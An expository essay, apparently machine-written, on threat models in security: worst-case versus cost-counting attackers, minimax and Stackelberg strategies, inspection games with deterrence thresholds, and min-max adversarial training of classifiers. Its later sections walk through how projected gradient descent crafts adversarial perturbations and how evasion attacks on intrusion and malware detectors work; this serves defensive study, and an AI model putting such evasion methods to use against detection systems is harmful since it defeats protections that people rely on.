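# Worst-case adversary models and attackers who count costs

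## Threat models and the game theory they use

Anyone analysing a system's security has to specify what kind of attacker it faces. One common choice is the worst-case adversary, who takes whichever action hurts the defender most among those the analyst permits. The alternative is an attacker with separate aims, who spends resources on each attempt and may decide not to attack. The two models can lead to quite different advice about the same system, such as a bank's login page.

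The traditional threat model, as Herley describes it in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (posted 2016), assumes that an attacker who wants access to a bank customer's account will try everything: guessing the password, phishing for it, planting a keylogger, looking over the customer's shoulder, and researching the answer to the backup question. Under this model, the bank must block every attack. Blocking all but one achieves nothing, because a persistent attacker will get in through the one that remains. Herley accepts this model for high-assurance settings but rejects it for ordinary cybercrime.

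Now suppose that a criminal attacking the same login must make a profit. Stealing a password is not enough, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them. The thief also needs a money mule, who accepts a reversible transfer from the victim's account and sends the money on irreversibly. A mule can make only one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce, and Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits the trade more than the supply of passwords does. Some ways of getting the password are also too expensive to be worthwhile. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get a thief into an account, but, as *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out, finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. The worst-case analysis requires the bank to defend against that attack even though a criminal whose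 attacks must be profitable on average will mostly not attempt it.

### What goes into a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, defines the term only by the capabilities the analyst assumes the attacker has, which are information, computing power and control of the system. In the guide, a threat model serves to identify the threats that matter and to put others explicitly out of scope. The guide's own model of the internet, for example, assumes an attacker who can read, delete, alter and forge any message on the network but has not broken into the computers at either end.

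The attacker's wants are missing from that definition. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, include them, and sort attacks by whether the attacker means to disrupt a service, force wrong outputs or extract private information. This identifies the damage but does not say what it is worth to anyone. For that an analyst needs an attacker utility, a number for each outcome that is higher the more the attacker likes it. A simple version is

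$$u_A = p\,g - c - q\,\ell$$

where $p$ is the chance that the attack succeeds and $g$ the gain if it does. The term $c$ is the attack cost, meaning whatever the attacker gives up to attack, such as money, labour, computation or a tool that stops working once used. Herley insists on counting the cost of finding suitable victims and of turning access into cash. The last term, $q\,\ell$, is the detection cost: the probability of being noticed times the loss that follows, which may be punishment, a closed account or a burnt exploit. Defenders can act on that term too, which is the basis of deterrence.

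An attack budget is a cruder way to model costs. It sets a limit $B$ on total attack cost and rules out every attack that exceeds it, but spending within the limit doesn't reduce the attacker's payoff. An attacker with a budget of a thousand dollars is therefore willing to spend all of it to steal one dollar, while an attacker who weighs costs against gains would not. If attacks cost nothing or the prize is infinitely valuable, Herley's profit-seeking attacker has no reason to hold back, and the model reduces to the traditional one.

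### Four meanings of "worst case"

People use the phrase "worst case" for at least four different assumptions, and an analyst can make any of them without the others.

One assumption is that the two sides have opposed goals, so the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears. Real attackers often don't fit this. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) cite counter-terrorism research in which the attacker also cares about the expense of mounting an attack and the propaganda value of the target, both of which may matter little to the defender.

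Another assumption is that the attacker has unlimited resources and no costs. Few analysts adopt it in full because, as Rescorla and Korver observe, nearly every system is vulnerable to an attacker with enough dedication and resources.

"Worst case" can also mean that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. In machine learning, this is the white-box attacker, who knows the training data and the model's architecture and settings. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this assumption is very strong but justify it as a way to test systems against worst-case adversaries. They regard black-box attacks, which need little or no inside knowledge, as the most practical. When the defence is random, as with a patrol that varies its route, knowing the probability of each route is different from knowing where the patrol is tonight.

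The remaining assumption is perfect play, meaning that the attacker finds the best available option and carries it out without mistakes. Textbook game theory assumes this. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017), for instance, assumes that both players maximise their own utility and that each knows the other's options and payoffs. Assuming perfect play is reliably pessimistic only when the attacker's and defender's goals are opposed. If the attacker wants something else, a mistake can harm what the defender cares about most.

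### The games and their solutions

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the table below, a bank has one fraud team, which can watch either money transfers or the loyalty-points scheme, and a thief can raid either. The first number in each cell is the bank's payoff and the second is the thief's. The numbers come from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), and the bank is added here as an illustration.

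| | Thief raids transfers | Thief raids points |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank watches points** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bank watches transfers** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The thief gets a payoff of 1 for raiding whatever the team is not watching and 0 otherwise. A raid on transfers lowers the bank's payoff by 2 more than a raid on points does, even if the team keeps the thief from getting the proceeds, because the bank still has to clean up. Watching transfers lowers the bank's payoff by an extra 1 because it delays honest customers.

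Write $d$ for the defender's strategy, $a$ for the attacker's, and $u_D$ and $u_A$ for their payoffs. Either side may play a mixed strategy, which means choosing actions at random with fixed probabilities, and the payoffs are then averages. A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss:

$$u_A(d,a) = -u_D(d,a) \quad \text{for every } d \text{ and } a$$

In a general-sum game, $u_D$ and $u_A$ can be any two functions, so both sides can lose or both can gain. The bank's game is general-sum. If the team is watching transfers and the thief switches from transfers to points, the bank goes from 0 to 2 and the thief from 0 to 1.

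A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what the other player does. For the attacker,

$$BR(d) = \arg\max_{a}\, u_A(d,a)$$

The thief's best response is to raid whatever the bank leaves unwatched. The bank's best response is always to watch points, because each number in the top row is 1 higher than the one below it.

A maximin strategy makes the defender's own guaranteed payoff as large as possible:

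$$\max_{d}\,\min_{a}\; u_D(d,a)$$

If the bank watches transfers with probability $x$, it gets $1-x$ from a raid on transfers and $3-x$ from a raid on points. Since $1-x$ is always lower, the maximin choice is $x=0$. The bank then always watches points and is guaranteed at least 1.

A minimax strategy makes the attacker's best achievable payoff as small as possible:

$$\min_{d}\,\max_{a}\; u_A(d,a)$$

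The thief gets $1-x$ from transfers or $x$ from points. The larger of these is smallest at $x=\tfrac12$, where the thief gets at most one half.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(d^*,a^*)$, each a best response to the other, with neither player moving first:

$$u_D(d^*,a^*) \ge u_D(d,a^*) \;\text{ and }\; u_A(d^*,a^*) \ge u_A(d^*,a) \quad \text{for every } d \text{ and } a$$

Every game with finitely many actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may randomize among their actions. This game has only one, in which the bank watches points, the thief raids transfers, and each gets a payoff of 1.

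A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker best-responds to it:

$$\max_{d}\; u_D\big(d,\,BR(d)\big)$$

If the bank commits to watching transfers all the time, the thief goes for points and the bank gets 2. The bank does better still by watching transfers 51 per cent of the time. The thief still prefers points, by 0.51 to 0.49, and the bank's average rises to 2.49. At 50 per cent the thief is indifferent, and game theorists conventionally assume that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, which gives the bank 2.5. Conitzer explains that the commitment has to be binding, because if the bank merely announced it, the bank would gain by going back to watching points and the thief would expect it to.

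The minimax and Stackelberg strategies are both an even split in this table only because of the particular payoffs. Adding 2 to both of the thief's payoffs in the top row leaves every best response unchanged, so the Stackelberg strategy stays the same, but the minimax strategy changes to watching transfers all the time.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

In a zero-sum game these distinctions disappear. John von Neumann proved the central result in 1928. For any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions,

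$$\max_{d}\,\min_{a}\; u_D(d,a) \;=\; \min_{a}\,\max_{d}\; u_D(d,a)$$

where both sides may use mixed strategies. The left side is the most that a defender can secure against an attacker who knows the odds and picks the worst reply. The right side is the lowest payoff to which an attacker can hold a defender who knows the attacker's odds. Take a guard with two equally valuable doors and one thief. A guard who always stands at the same door loses every time to a thief who knows it. A guard who tosses a coin stops the thief half the time on average, whichever door the thief tries, and a thief who tosses a coin can hold any guard to that same half.

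Game theorists call the common number the value of the game. A maximin defender gets at least the value on average, whatever the attacker does. This guarantee follows from the left side alone and doesn't depend on the theorem. The equality means that a competent attacker with opposed goals can hold the defender to the value, so the guarantee is not needlessly low. It also means that there is no advantage in moving first or second, so the defender's maximin, minimax, Nash and Stackelberg strategies coincide in zero-sum games.

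The guarantee is an average, so the guard still loses half the time. It holds when the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome of the draw; Conitzer notes that randomising gains the defender nothing if the attacker sees the outcome before acting. The minimum is also taken only over the attacks that the threat model lists. A protocol that withstands every network attacker in Rescorla and Korver's model is not guaranteed to withstand someone who has broken into one of the two computers.

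Within those limits, the guarantee holds even if the defender is wrong about the attacker's goals, because it does not depend on $u_A$. A thief with odd motives, little money or poor judgement still has to choose one of the listed actions, and the defender has already allowed for the worst of them. The maximin payoff is therefore a lower bound on the defender's payoff in general-sum games too. This matters when the attacker's motives are obscure, as Rass, König and Schauer (2017), in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory*, say they often are in stealthy, long-term intrusions. A Stackelberg defender, by contrast, has to know the attacker's payoffs to choose a commitment.

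The floor depends on using the defender's payoffs. An analyst who starts from the attacker's payoffs and reverses the signs gets the minimax strategy, which in a general-sum game limits the attacker's payoff but may not maximize the defender's guaranteed payoff. In the bank's table, it caps the thief's payoff at one half but lets the bank's payoff fall to one half, below the floor of 1. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker. The defender has a single guard and earns 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker, depending on the target. The minimax strategy guards each target a third of the time and guarantees the defender 1/3. The maximin strategy guards them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 and guarantees 6/11.

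A floor can also be well below what the defender could get. The maximin bank doesn't watch transfers, because doing so costs it 1 and achieves nothing against a thief who raids them regardless. But the thief in the table would go elsewhere if the bank watched transfers slightly more than half the time. That would give the bank 2.49, while the maximin plan gives it 1.

The bank collects the extra 1.49 only if the thief goes for points. If the thief raids transfers anyway, the 51 per cent policy yields 0.49, about half the guaranteed amount. The gamble is therefore worth taking if the bank thinks the chance that the thief will go for points is above roughly one in four. But the thief gives up only 0.02 by raiding transfers, so a small misjudgement on either side could change the thief's choice. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) finds that this problem is general. For almost all payoffs, when the best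 commitment is mixed, it is unstable to small deviations in the follower's response. The bank can strengthen the thief's preference for points by watching transfers three-quarters of the time. The thief then gets 0.75 from points and 0.25 from transfers, while the bank gets 2.25 if the thief chooses points and 0.25 if not.

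## How attack costs and punishment change the defender's best choice

The bank in the example above gained from commitment even though its thief had no attack costs and faced no punishment. An inspection game includes both, with one side deciding whether to break a rule and the other deciding whether to check. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) trace the subject to arms-control problems of the 1960s. Game theorists have since applied it to tax audits and fare evasion.

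### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a successful attack gains the attacker $G = 100$ and costs the defender $L = 200$. Every attack costs the attacker $c = 20$. If the defender catches the attack, it does no damage, and the attacker gains nothing and pays a penalty of $F = 60$. The defender can choose any probability $p$ of catching an attack, at a cost of $100p$. An attacker who doesn't attack gets 0.

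The attacker's expected payoff from attacking is

$$(1-p)\,G - c - p\,F = 80 - 160p$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is above the deterrence threshold

$$p^* = \frac{G-c}{G+F} = \frac{80}{160} = 0.5$$

The numerator is the attacker's profit if nobody checks. The denominator is the attacker's loss from being detected, which is the prize plus the penalty.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) derive a threshold of the same form for people who falsify details to get past an automated scoring rule, such as a lender's. In their running example, approval is worth 1 to an applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so getting caught lowers the payoff by 2. Faking a report of assets costs 0.2, and earning a genuine credential costs 0.6. Faking therefore saves the applicant 0.4, and a detection probability of 0.2 is enough to cancel that saving. The applicant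 fakes when the detection probability is 0.05 and earns the credential when it is 0.4. A decent honest alternative lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence. In the inspection game, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 if the attacker could earn 40 legally.

### Three expected losses

A defender who assumes that an attack always comes expects to lose $200(1-p) + 100p$, or $200 - 100p$. Increasing detection saves twice what it costs, so the best choice is $p = 1$, with a loss of 100. This is also the maximin strategy, since any lower $p$ allows a loss above 100.

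If both sides move at once, neither can settle on a fixed action. A defender who expects no attack stops checking, which makes attacking profitable, which makes checking worthwhile again. In the Nash equilibrium each side randomises so as to leave the other indifferent. The attacker is indifferent at $p = 0.5$. If an attack comes with probability $q$, the defender's expected loss is

$$200q(1-p) + 100p = 200q + p\,(100 - 200q)$$

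and $p$ drops out of this at $q = 0.5$. The loss is then 100.

Third, the defender can commit openly to a $p$ just above 0.5. The attacker then does better by not attacking, so the defender's only loss comes from running the checks.

| Defender's approach | Detection probability | Attack probability | Cost of checking | Expected damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an attack always comes | 1 | 1 (assumed) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
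| Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Open commitment | just above 0.5 | 0 | about 50 | 0 | about 50 |

The first two losses are equal because in the Nash equilibrium the defender is indifferent between all detection rates, including $p = 1$, and $p = 1$ gives a loss of 100 whatever the attacker does. The Nash loss is therefore 100 for any penalty and any attack cost below $G$. (If the attack cost is above $G$, attacking is not worthwhile and the defender needn't check at all.) Replacing the worst case with an accurate model of the attacker's costs does not reduce this defender's loss if that is the only change.

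With commitment, the defender's loss is $100p^*$, which depends on attack costs and penalties. If the attacker faced neither, $p^*$ would be 1 and commitment would save nothing. An attack cost of 20 with no penalty reduces the loss to 80, a penalty of 60 with no attack cost reduces it to 62.5, and the two together reduce it to 50. The attacker's expected payoff is 0 both in the Nash equilibrium and under commitment, so the defender's saving doesn't make the attacker worse off. The defender saves by avoiding attacks that did damage but only broke even for the attacker.

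Raising the penalty shows the same contrast. Suppose $F$ rises from 60 to 220, which lowers $p^*$ to 0.25. In the new Nash equilibrium, the defender spends 25 on checking instead of 50. The attack probability stays at one half, but more attacks get through, so expected damage rises from 50 to 75. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the general rule that each side's equilibrium probabilities depend only on the other side's payoffs. A harsher penalty changes the attacker's payoffs, so it changes how often the defender checks. A committed defender's loss, by contrast, would fall from 50 to 25.

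People probably don't behave quite like this. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which studies a game between a solver and an auditor who may check its work, calls the result the "paradox of penalties" and summarises laboratory experiments on it. Higher punishment did reduce inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the penalty more than they would in equilibrium. A defender facing such people might therefore gain something from penalties even without a formal commitment, though the equilibrium can't be used to estimate how much.

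Taken literally, the formula also implies that penalties should be enormous, because $p^*$ approaches zero as $F$ grows. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti rule this out by capping the severity of punishment, on the grounds that statutes and limited liability limit it in practice. In their model, harm to honest people whom an audit wrongly flags is the only reason to prefer frequent, mild punishment to rare, severe punishment.

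### Zero-sum games with an attack cost added

There is a general reason why attack costs by themselves change so little. Suppose an attacker wants to hurt the defender but has to pay for each attack. The attacker's payoff is then the defender's loss minus a cost $c(a)$ that depends only on the attacker's own action:

$$u_A(d,a) = -u_D(d,a) - c(a)$$

Now credit the defender with whatever the attacker spends:

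$$\hat u_D(d,a) = u_D(d,a) + c(a) = -u_A(d,a)$$

The adjusted game is zero-sum. The credit doesn't affect the defender's best responses, because for any given attack it is the same whatever the defender does. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) states the principle for two-player games. Adding a term to a player's payoff that depends only on the opponent's action preserves every best response, and so preserves the whole set of Nash equilibria. The defender's Nash strategies in the original game are therefore the minimax strategies of the adjusted one, which solve

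$$\min_d\,\max_a\,\big[-u_D(d,a) - c(a)\big]$$

This defender still solves a minimax problem, preparing for the worst attack, but ranks attacks by damage minus cost. An expensive attack may rank lower, so costs can change what the defender guards against.

The inspection game fits this pattern after some rearrangement, which is needed because whether the attacker pays the penalty depends on the defender as well. A penalty of 60 for failure is equivalent to a fee of 60 on every attack, refunded if the attack succeeds. The payoff from attacking is then $160(1-p) - 80$. Multiplying by 1.25 gives $200(1-p) - 100$ without changing the attacker's preferences. The first term is exactly the defender's expected damage, and the second is a flat cost of attacking. The attacker's payoff still omits the defender's spending on checks, but adding it wouldn't change what the attacker does, because it depends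 only on the defender's action.

Games that allow this kind of rearrangement are strategically zero-sum, a class that Moulin and Vial defined in 1978. Korzhyk and colleagues set out the test. Put the defender's payoffs in a matrix $A$ and the attacker's in a matrix $B$, with a row for each defender action and a column for each attacker action. The game is strategically zero-sum if and only if there are positive numbers $u$ and $v$ such that

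$$uA + vB = U + V$$

where all the columns of $U$ are identical and all the rows of $V$ are identical. In other words, the weighted sum of the two payoffs has to split into a part that depends only on the defender's action and a part that depends only on the attacker's. In the inspection game, with checking in the top row and attacking in the left column, $u = 1$ and $v = 1.25$ work:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -100 & -100 \\ -200 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 1.25\begin{pmatrix} -80 & 0 \\ 80 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -100 & -100 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -100 & 0 \\ -100 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

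Passing the test means little for a game this small, because any two-by-two game whose best responses form a cycle, as they do here, passes. For larger games the test is harder to pass but still practical to run. According to *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (2019), a computer can run it and find the equivalent zero-sum game, if there is one, in time of order $m^3n^3$ when the two sides have $m$ and $n$ actions.

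### Why the equivalence fails under commitment

The argument above relies on the attacker's action staying fixed while the defender compares options. But a defender who commits first chooses partly to change that action. The credit is then $c(BR(d))$, which varies with $d$, so adding it changes the problem.

In the inspection game, the adjusted defender receives a credit of 100 for every attack. At $p = 0.5$, the real defender loses 150 if an attack comes and 50 if it doesn't, while the adjusted defender loses 50 either way and so gains nothing from deterrence. Commitment reduces the real defender's loss from 100 to 50, but the adjusted defender loses 50 with or without it. The equivalence depends on the credit being irrelevant, but the credit equals the whole benefit of deterring the attack.

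*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2018) examines when the maximin, Nash and commitment payoffs coincide, as they do in zero-sum games. They still coincide in "weakly unilaterally competitive" games, where a player who gains by switching actions never makes the other player better off. The inspection game shows why they need not coincide in strategically zero-sum games. If the defender checks with probability 0.75, giving up the attack raises the attacker's payoff from −40 to 0 and reduces the defender's loss from 125 to 75. Both sides would rather have no attack than one the defender will probably catch, and commitment lets the defender use that common interest.

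Commitment can't leave the defender worse off than Nash play if the attacker sees the commitment, best-responds to it and breaks ties in the defender's favor, because the defender could always commit to the Nash strategy. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) establish this for two-player games in general. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that, leaving aside games with accidental ties, commitment is strictly better for the leader if both sides use all their actions in the Nash equilibrium and the leader's equilibrium strategy is not a maximin strategy. The inspection game meets this condition, since the defender's Nash strategy is $p = 0.5$ and the maximin strategy is $p = 1$.

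The defender's strategy may stay the same. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that in games of this kind, an inspector who commits to a strategy checks with the same probability as in the Nash equilibrium, but the other side then obeys the rules with certainty instead of randomising. Michael Maschler had essentially observed this in the 1960s.

Von Stengel's main model spreads a fixed number of inspections over a longer period, which limits what commitment can do because deterrence ends when the inspections run out. Suppose there are two days, one inspection and one intended violation. An undetected violation gives the violator 1 and the inspector −1, and a detected one gives the violator −1 and the inspector −1/2. His formulas give the inspector an expected loss of 2/3 in the Nash equilibrium and 1/3 under commitment. The committed inspector checks on the first day with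 probability 1/3. The violator complies that day, but if the inspection has been used, it violates on the second day without risk of detection.

### What breaks the equivalence

A game remains equivalent to a zero-sum game when an attack cost that depends only on the attacker's action is added. The same is true of any benefit the attacker gets regardless of the defence, such as publicity that comes even if the attempt fails. The equivalence breaks when the ratio of the attacker's loss to the defender's gain from stopping an attack varies between attacks.

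A game can fail Moulin and Vial's test when the two sides value targets differently. In Korzhyk and colleagues' three-target game, guarding the attacked target always lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 but raises the defender's by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the target. No single pair of weights can balance all three, so the game fails the test. With a single guard, this requires at least three targets, because some pair of weights always works for two. Korzhyk and colleagues use a different argument to recover part of the minimax structure for games with many targets.

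The equivalence also fails if some attacks help the attacker without harming the defender. Suppose the attacker in the inspection game could also use the defender's idle computers, gaining 30 if undetected and incurring the penalty otherwise, at no loss to the defender. Checking would substantially lower the attacker's expected payoff but save the defender nothing, so no positive weights could make the two effects cancel. The bank's game fails the test for a similar reason. Watching the scheme that the thief raids denies the thief the proceeds but doesn't reduce the bank's loss from the raid.

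### What commitment requires

A defender who has deterred every attack still spends about 50 on checks that catch no one, and would save that money by stopping. But an attacker who expects the defender to stop will attack. The defender therefore needs a binding commitment to the announced rate of checks, and the attacker has to know about it.

Von Stengel suggests a roulette wheel or another randomising device whose odds the other side can verify. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector tells the other side its procedures and that these appear plausible. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cite published audit criteria, compulsory exam proctoring and statutory credential checks as cases where an institution fixes the policy in advance. A defender without such an arrangement might give someone else a separate reward for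 doing the checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes that this can restore commitment, but gives the supervisor and the supervised an opportunity to collude.

Even a defender who sincerely commits to a strategy can't be sure that attackers will observe it. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that some attackers won't pay for surveillance and that undercover officers are hard to observe. Their example of US air marshals shows that a commitment can also be hard to make believable. The best commitment may call for leaving certain flights unprotected, but marshals have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle travel as a civilian on some legs, but would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the hijackers would have to believe it.

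An attacker may also doubt the defender's ability to carry out checks. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that can't tell whether an inspector is able to audit at a useful rate. After enough periods without an audit, the firm expects few audits in future, even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible. Greater willingness to audit may not restore deterrence at that point. An audit that finds nothing wrong can interrupt the decline in the firm's expectations, because it shows that the inspector was able to carry one out.

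If the defender openly commits to $p = 0.51$ and the attacker attacks anyway, either because the attacker doesn't believe the commitment or because the defender has misjudged the attacker's payoffs, the expected loss is 149. The worst-case plan of checking everything would have cost 100. Since successful deterrence costs 51, the commitment is better than the worst-case plan only if the chance that it deters the attacker is above one half.

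## The worst-case adversary in machine learning and the attackers seen in practice

Research on attacks against machine learning has mostly assumed a worst-case adversary. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, to make a model misclassify them. Szegedy and colleagues reported the first ones in 2013. An altered photograph can look unchanged to a person and still get a different label from the model. The best-known defence is to train the model against the most harmful alterations that the threat model allows.

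### Min-max training

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters, $\theta$, to reduce a loss $L$, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Ordinary training reduces the average loss over many examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and a label $y$. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), trained models on a different objective:

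$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the perturbation set, the changes to an input that the threat model allows. For each input, the attacker picks the change $\delta$ in $S$ that raises the loss most. The defender picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. This is a zero-sum game against a white-box attacker, who chooses after seeing $\theta$. The idea is older than deep learning, and *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Wald's early work on statistical decisions.

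A common choice of $S$ lets the attacker change every input value by up to $\epsilon$. The largest change to any single value is the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$. Li and colleagues explain that this norm suits images because a limit on the largest change doesn't depend on how many pixels the image has.

One training step might use a photograph labelled "cat", with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.03$. The training program first adds a small random change to every pixel. It then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each one would raise the loss. It moves every pixel by, say, 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss and trims any total change that exceeds 0.03. After several rounds of this, it calculates the gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$ and adjusts them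 to reduce the loss on the altered photograph, which is still labelled "cat". The program has to recalculate the pixel changes each time it returns to the photograph, because the parameters have changed.

Researchers call this search projected gradient descent. It finds a harmful change, though not necessarily the worst one. Madry and colleagues found that searches from different random starting points often ended at similarly harmful changes, and took this as good evidence that the search works well enough. This does not prove it for a deep network, so a model that withstands this attack could still fail against a better one.

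For a linear classifier the worst change can be worked out exactly. Suppose the classifier computes a score $w\cdot x + b$ and predicts $+1$ if it is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The margin, $m = y\,(w\cdot x + b)$, is positive when the prediction is correct. Changing feature $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the margin by $y\,w_i\,\delta_i$. The most harmful permitted change is $\delta_i = -\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which lowers the margin by $\epsilon|w_i|$. Adding up all the features gives

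$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; m - \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;=\; m - \epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. Many tiny changes can therefore do a lot of damage together. With 10,000 pixels, a weight of 0.01 on each and $\epsilon = 0.01$, each change lowers the margin by only 0.0001, but all of them together lower it by 1. Min-max training of a linear classifier amounts to ordinary training with every margin reduced by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$.

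### The perturbation set as a price list

The attacker's problem stays the same if we drop the set $S$ and charge for changes instead:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;=\; \max_{\delta}\,\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - c(\delta)\big], \qquad c(\delta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \delta \in S\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The worst-case model assigns no cost to changes inside the allowed set and rules out all others. At $\epsilon = 0.03$, the attacker can alter a million pixels by 0.03 each but can't alter even one by 0.031. This limit is an attack budget measured by the size of the change instead of money.

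Earlier researchers modeled cost as rising more gradually. Li and colleagues describe a framework by Lowd and Meek in which a spammer starts with a message and edits it to get past a filter. Two edited messages may both get through, but one may have changed so much that it no longer serves the spammer's purpose. Norm limits are simpler to calculate and easier to build into training, which helps explain their popularity. Other models assign a finite cost to each change.

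A perturbation set either allows or forbids each change, and it can be wrong in two ways. One is to allow a change that no attacker could or would make. Many examples come from network intrusion detection systems, which flag suspicious traffic by classifying connections on measurements such as packet length and duration. Most research attacks alter those measurements directly. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that a real attacker sends packets and has no access to the measurements. Some measurements depend on how the target's computer replies. Others constrain each other, so that an attacker can't lengthen a connection while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. A perturbation set that allows every measurement to move independently by $\epsilon$ contains combinations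 that no traffic could produce, and a defender who trains against them may lose accuracy without gaining protection against real attacks.

The list can also rule out changes that take the attacker almost no effort. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* why the size of a change is a poor measure of difficulty for malware. The size of a change to a photograph matters because a person may look at the result. A malicious file doesn't have to look convincing to anyone, so its author can rewrite as much of it as they like provided that it still does its job. A defence that holds against small edits may therefore fail against a large one that takes no more effort.

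*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes a fraud against a Chinese government tax office, which used face recognition to validate invoices. The thieves obtained other people's photographs, animated them with deepfake software and collected $77 million. Because the thieves were not making small changes to pixels, a model that withstood every such change to a genuine photograph could still have accepted the fakes.

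In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues proposed that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers in a security context should give at least one realistic example of a system and a motivated attacker to whom the rules apply. They accepted a rough outline as the bare minimum. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems, and noted that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

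### What robust training costs

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues attribute this to weak signals that help prediction but are easy for an attacker to reverse. For example, suppose a linear classifier has one strong feature that equals the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$, 90 per cent of the time. It also has a hundred weak features that each average 0.2 in the direction of the correct label, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise and gives the right answer 97.7 per cent of the time, so ordinary training would favour them over the strong feature.

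If the attacker shifts every feature by 0.4, both classifiers lose 0.4 of margin because their weights sum to 1. The classifier that averages the weak features had a typical margin of 0.2, so its accuracy falls to 2.3 per cent. The one that uses the strong feature had a margin of 1 whenever it was right, so its accuracy stays at 90 per cent. Without an attack, this second classifier is 7.7 percentage points less accurate than the first, a loss worth accepting if attacks are common but not if there are none.

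Raff and colleagues calculate where the break-even point lies. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $q$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacked inputs than on others. Both assumptions favour robust training. If a mistake on an attacked input costs $r$ times as much as any other mistake, the two models do equally well when

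$$z = \frac{r\,q\,A}{1 - q + r\,q}$$

With equal costs, this reduces to $z = qA$. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using. This threshold falls if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes, to about 86 per cent at $r = 10$ and about 47 per cent at $r = 100$. Raff and colleagues think cost differences of this size are realistic for lending, where an honest customer may return a mistaken payment but a fraudster will have moved the money out of reach.

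This formula leaves out the computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues put the computation for robust training at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. The procedure described above implies a smaller multiple. Each round of the attack adds about one gradient calculation, so a training step with a ten-round attack takes about eleven times as much computation. Reaching the higher figures would also require larger models or longer training. Madry and colleagues note that model capacity matters for adversarial training, so some of that extra computation may be hard to avoid.

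Some robustness may be possible without robust training. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports tests of about 2,200 configurations of neural networks for intrusion detection. At a large $\epsilon$ of 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time against a network with one hidden layer, 30 input features and no robust training, but more than half the time against deeper networks with robust training. The small network also performed almost perfectly on unaltered traffic.

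The comparison has a weakness, however. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the small network resists attack partly because of gradient masking, which means the attack algorithm can't find a useful gradient to follow. Harmful changes may still exist, and an attacker who searches without gradients might find them.

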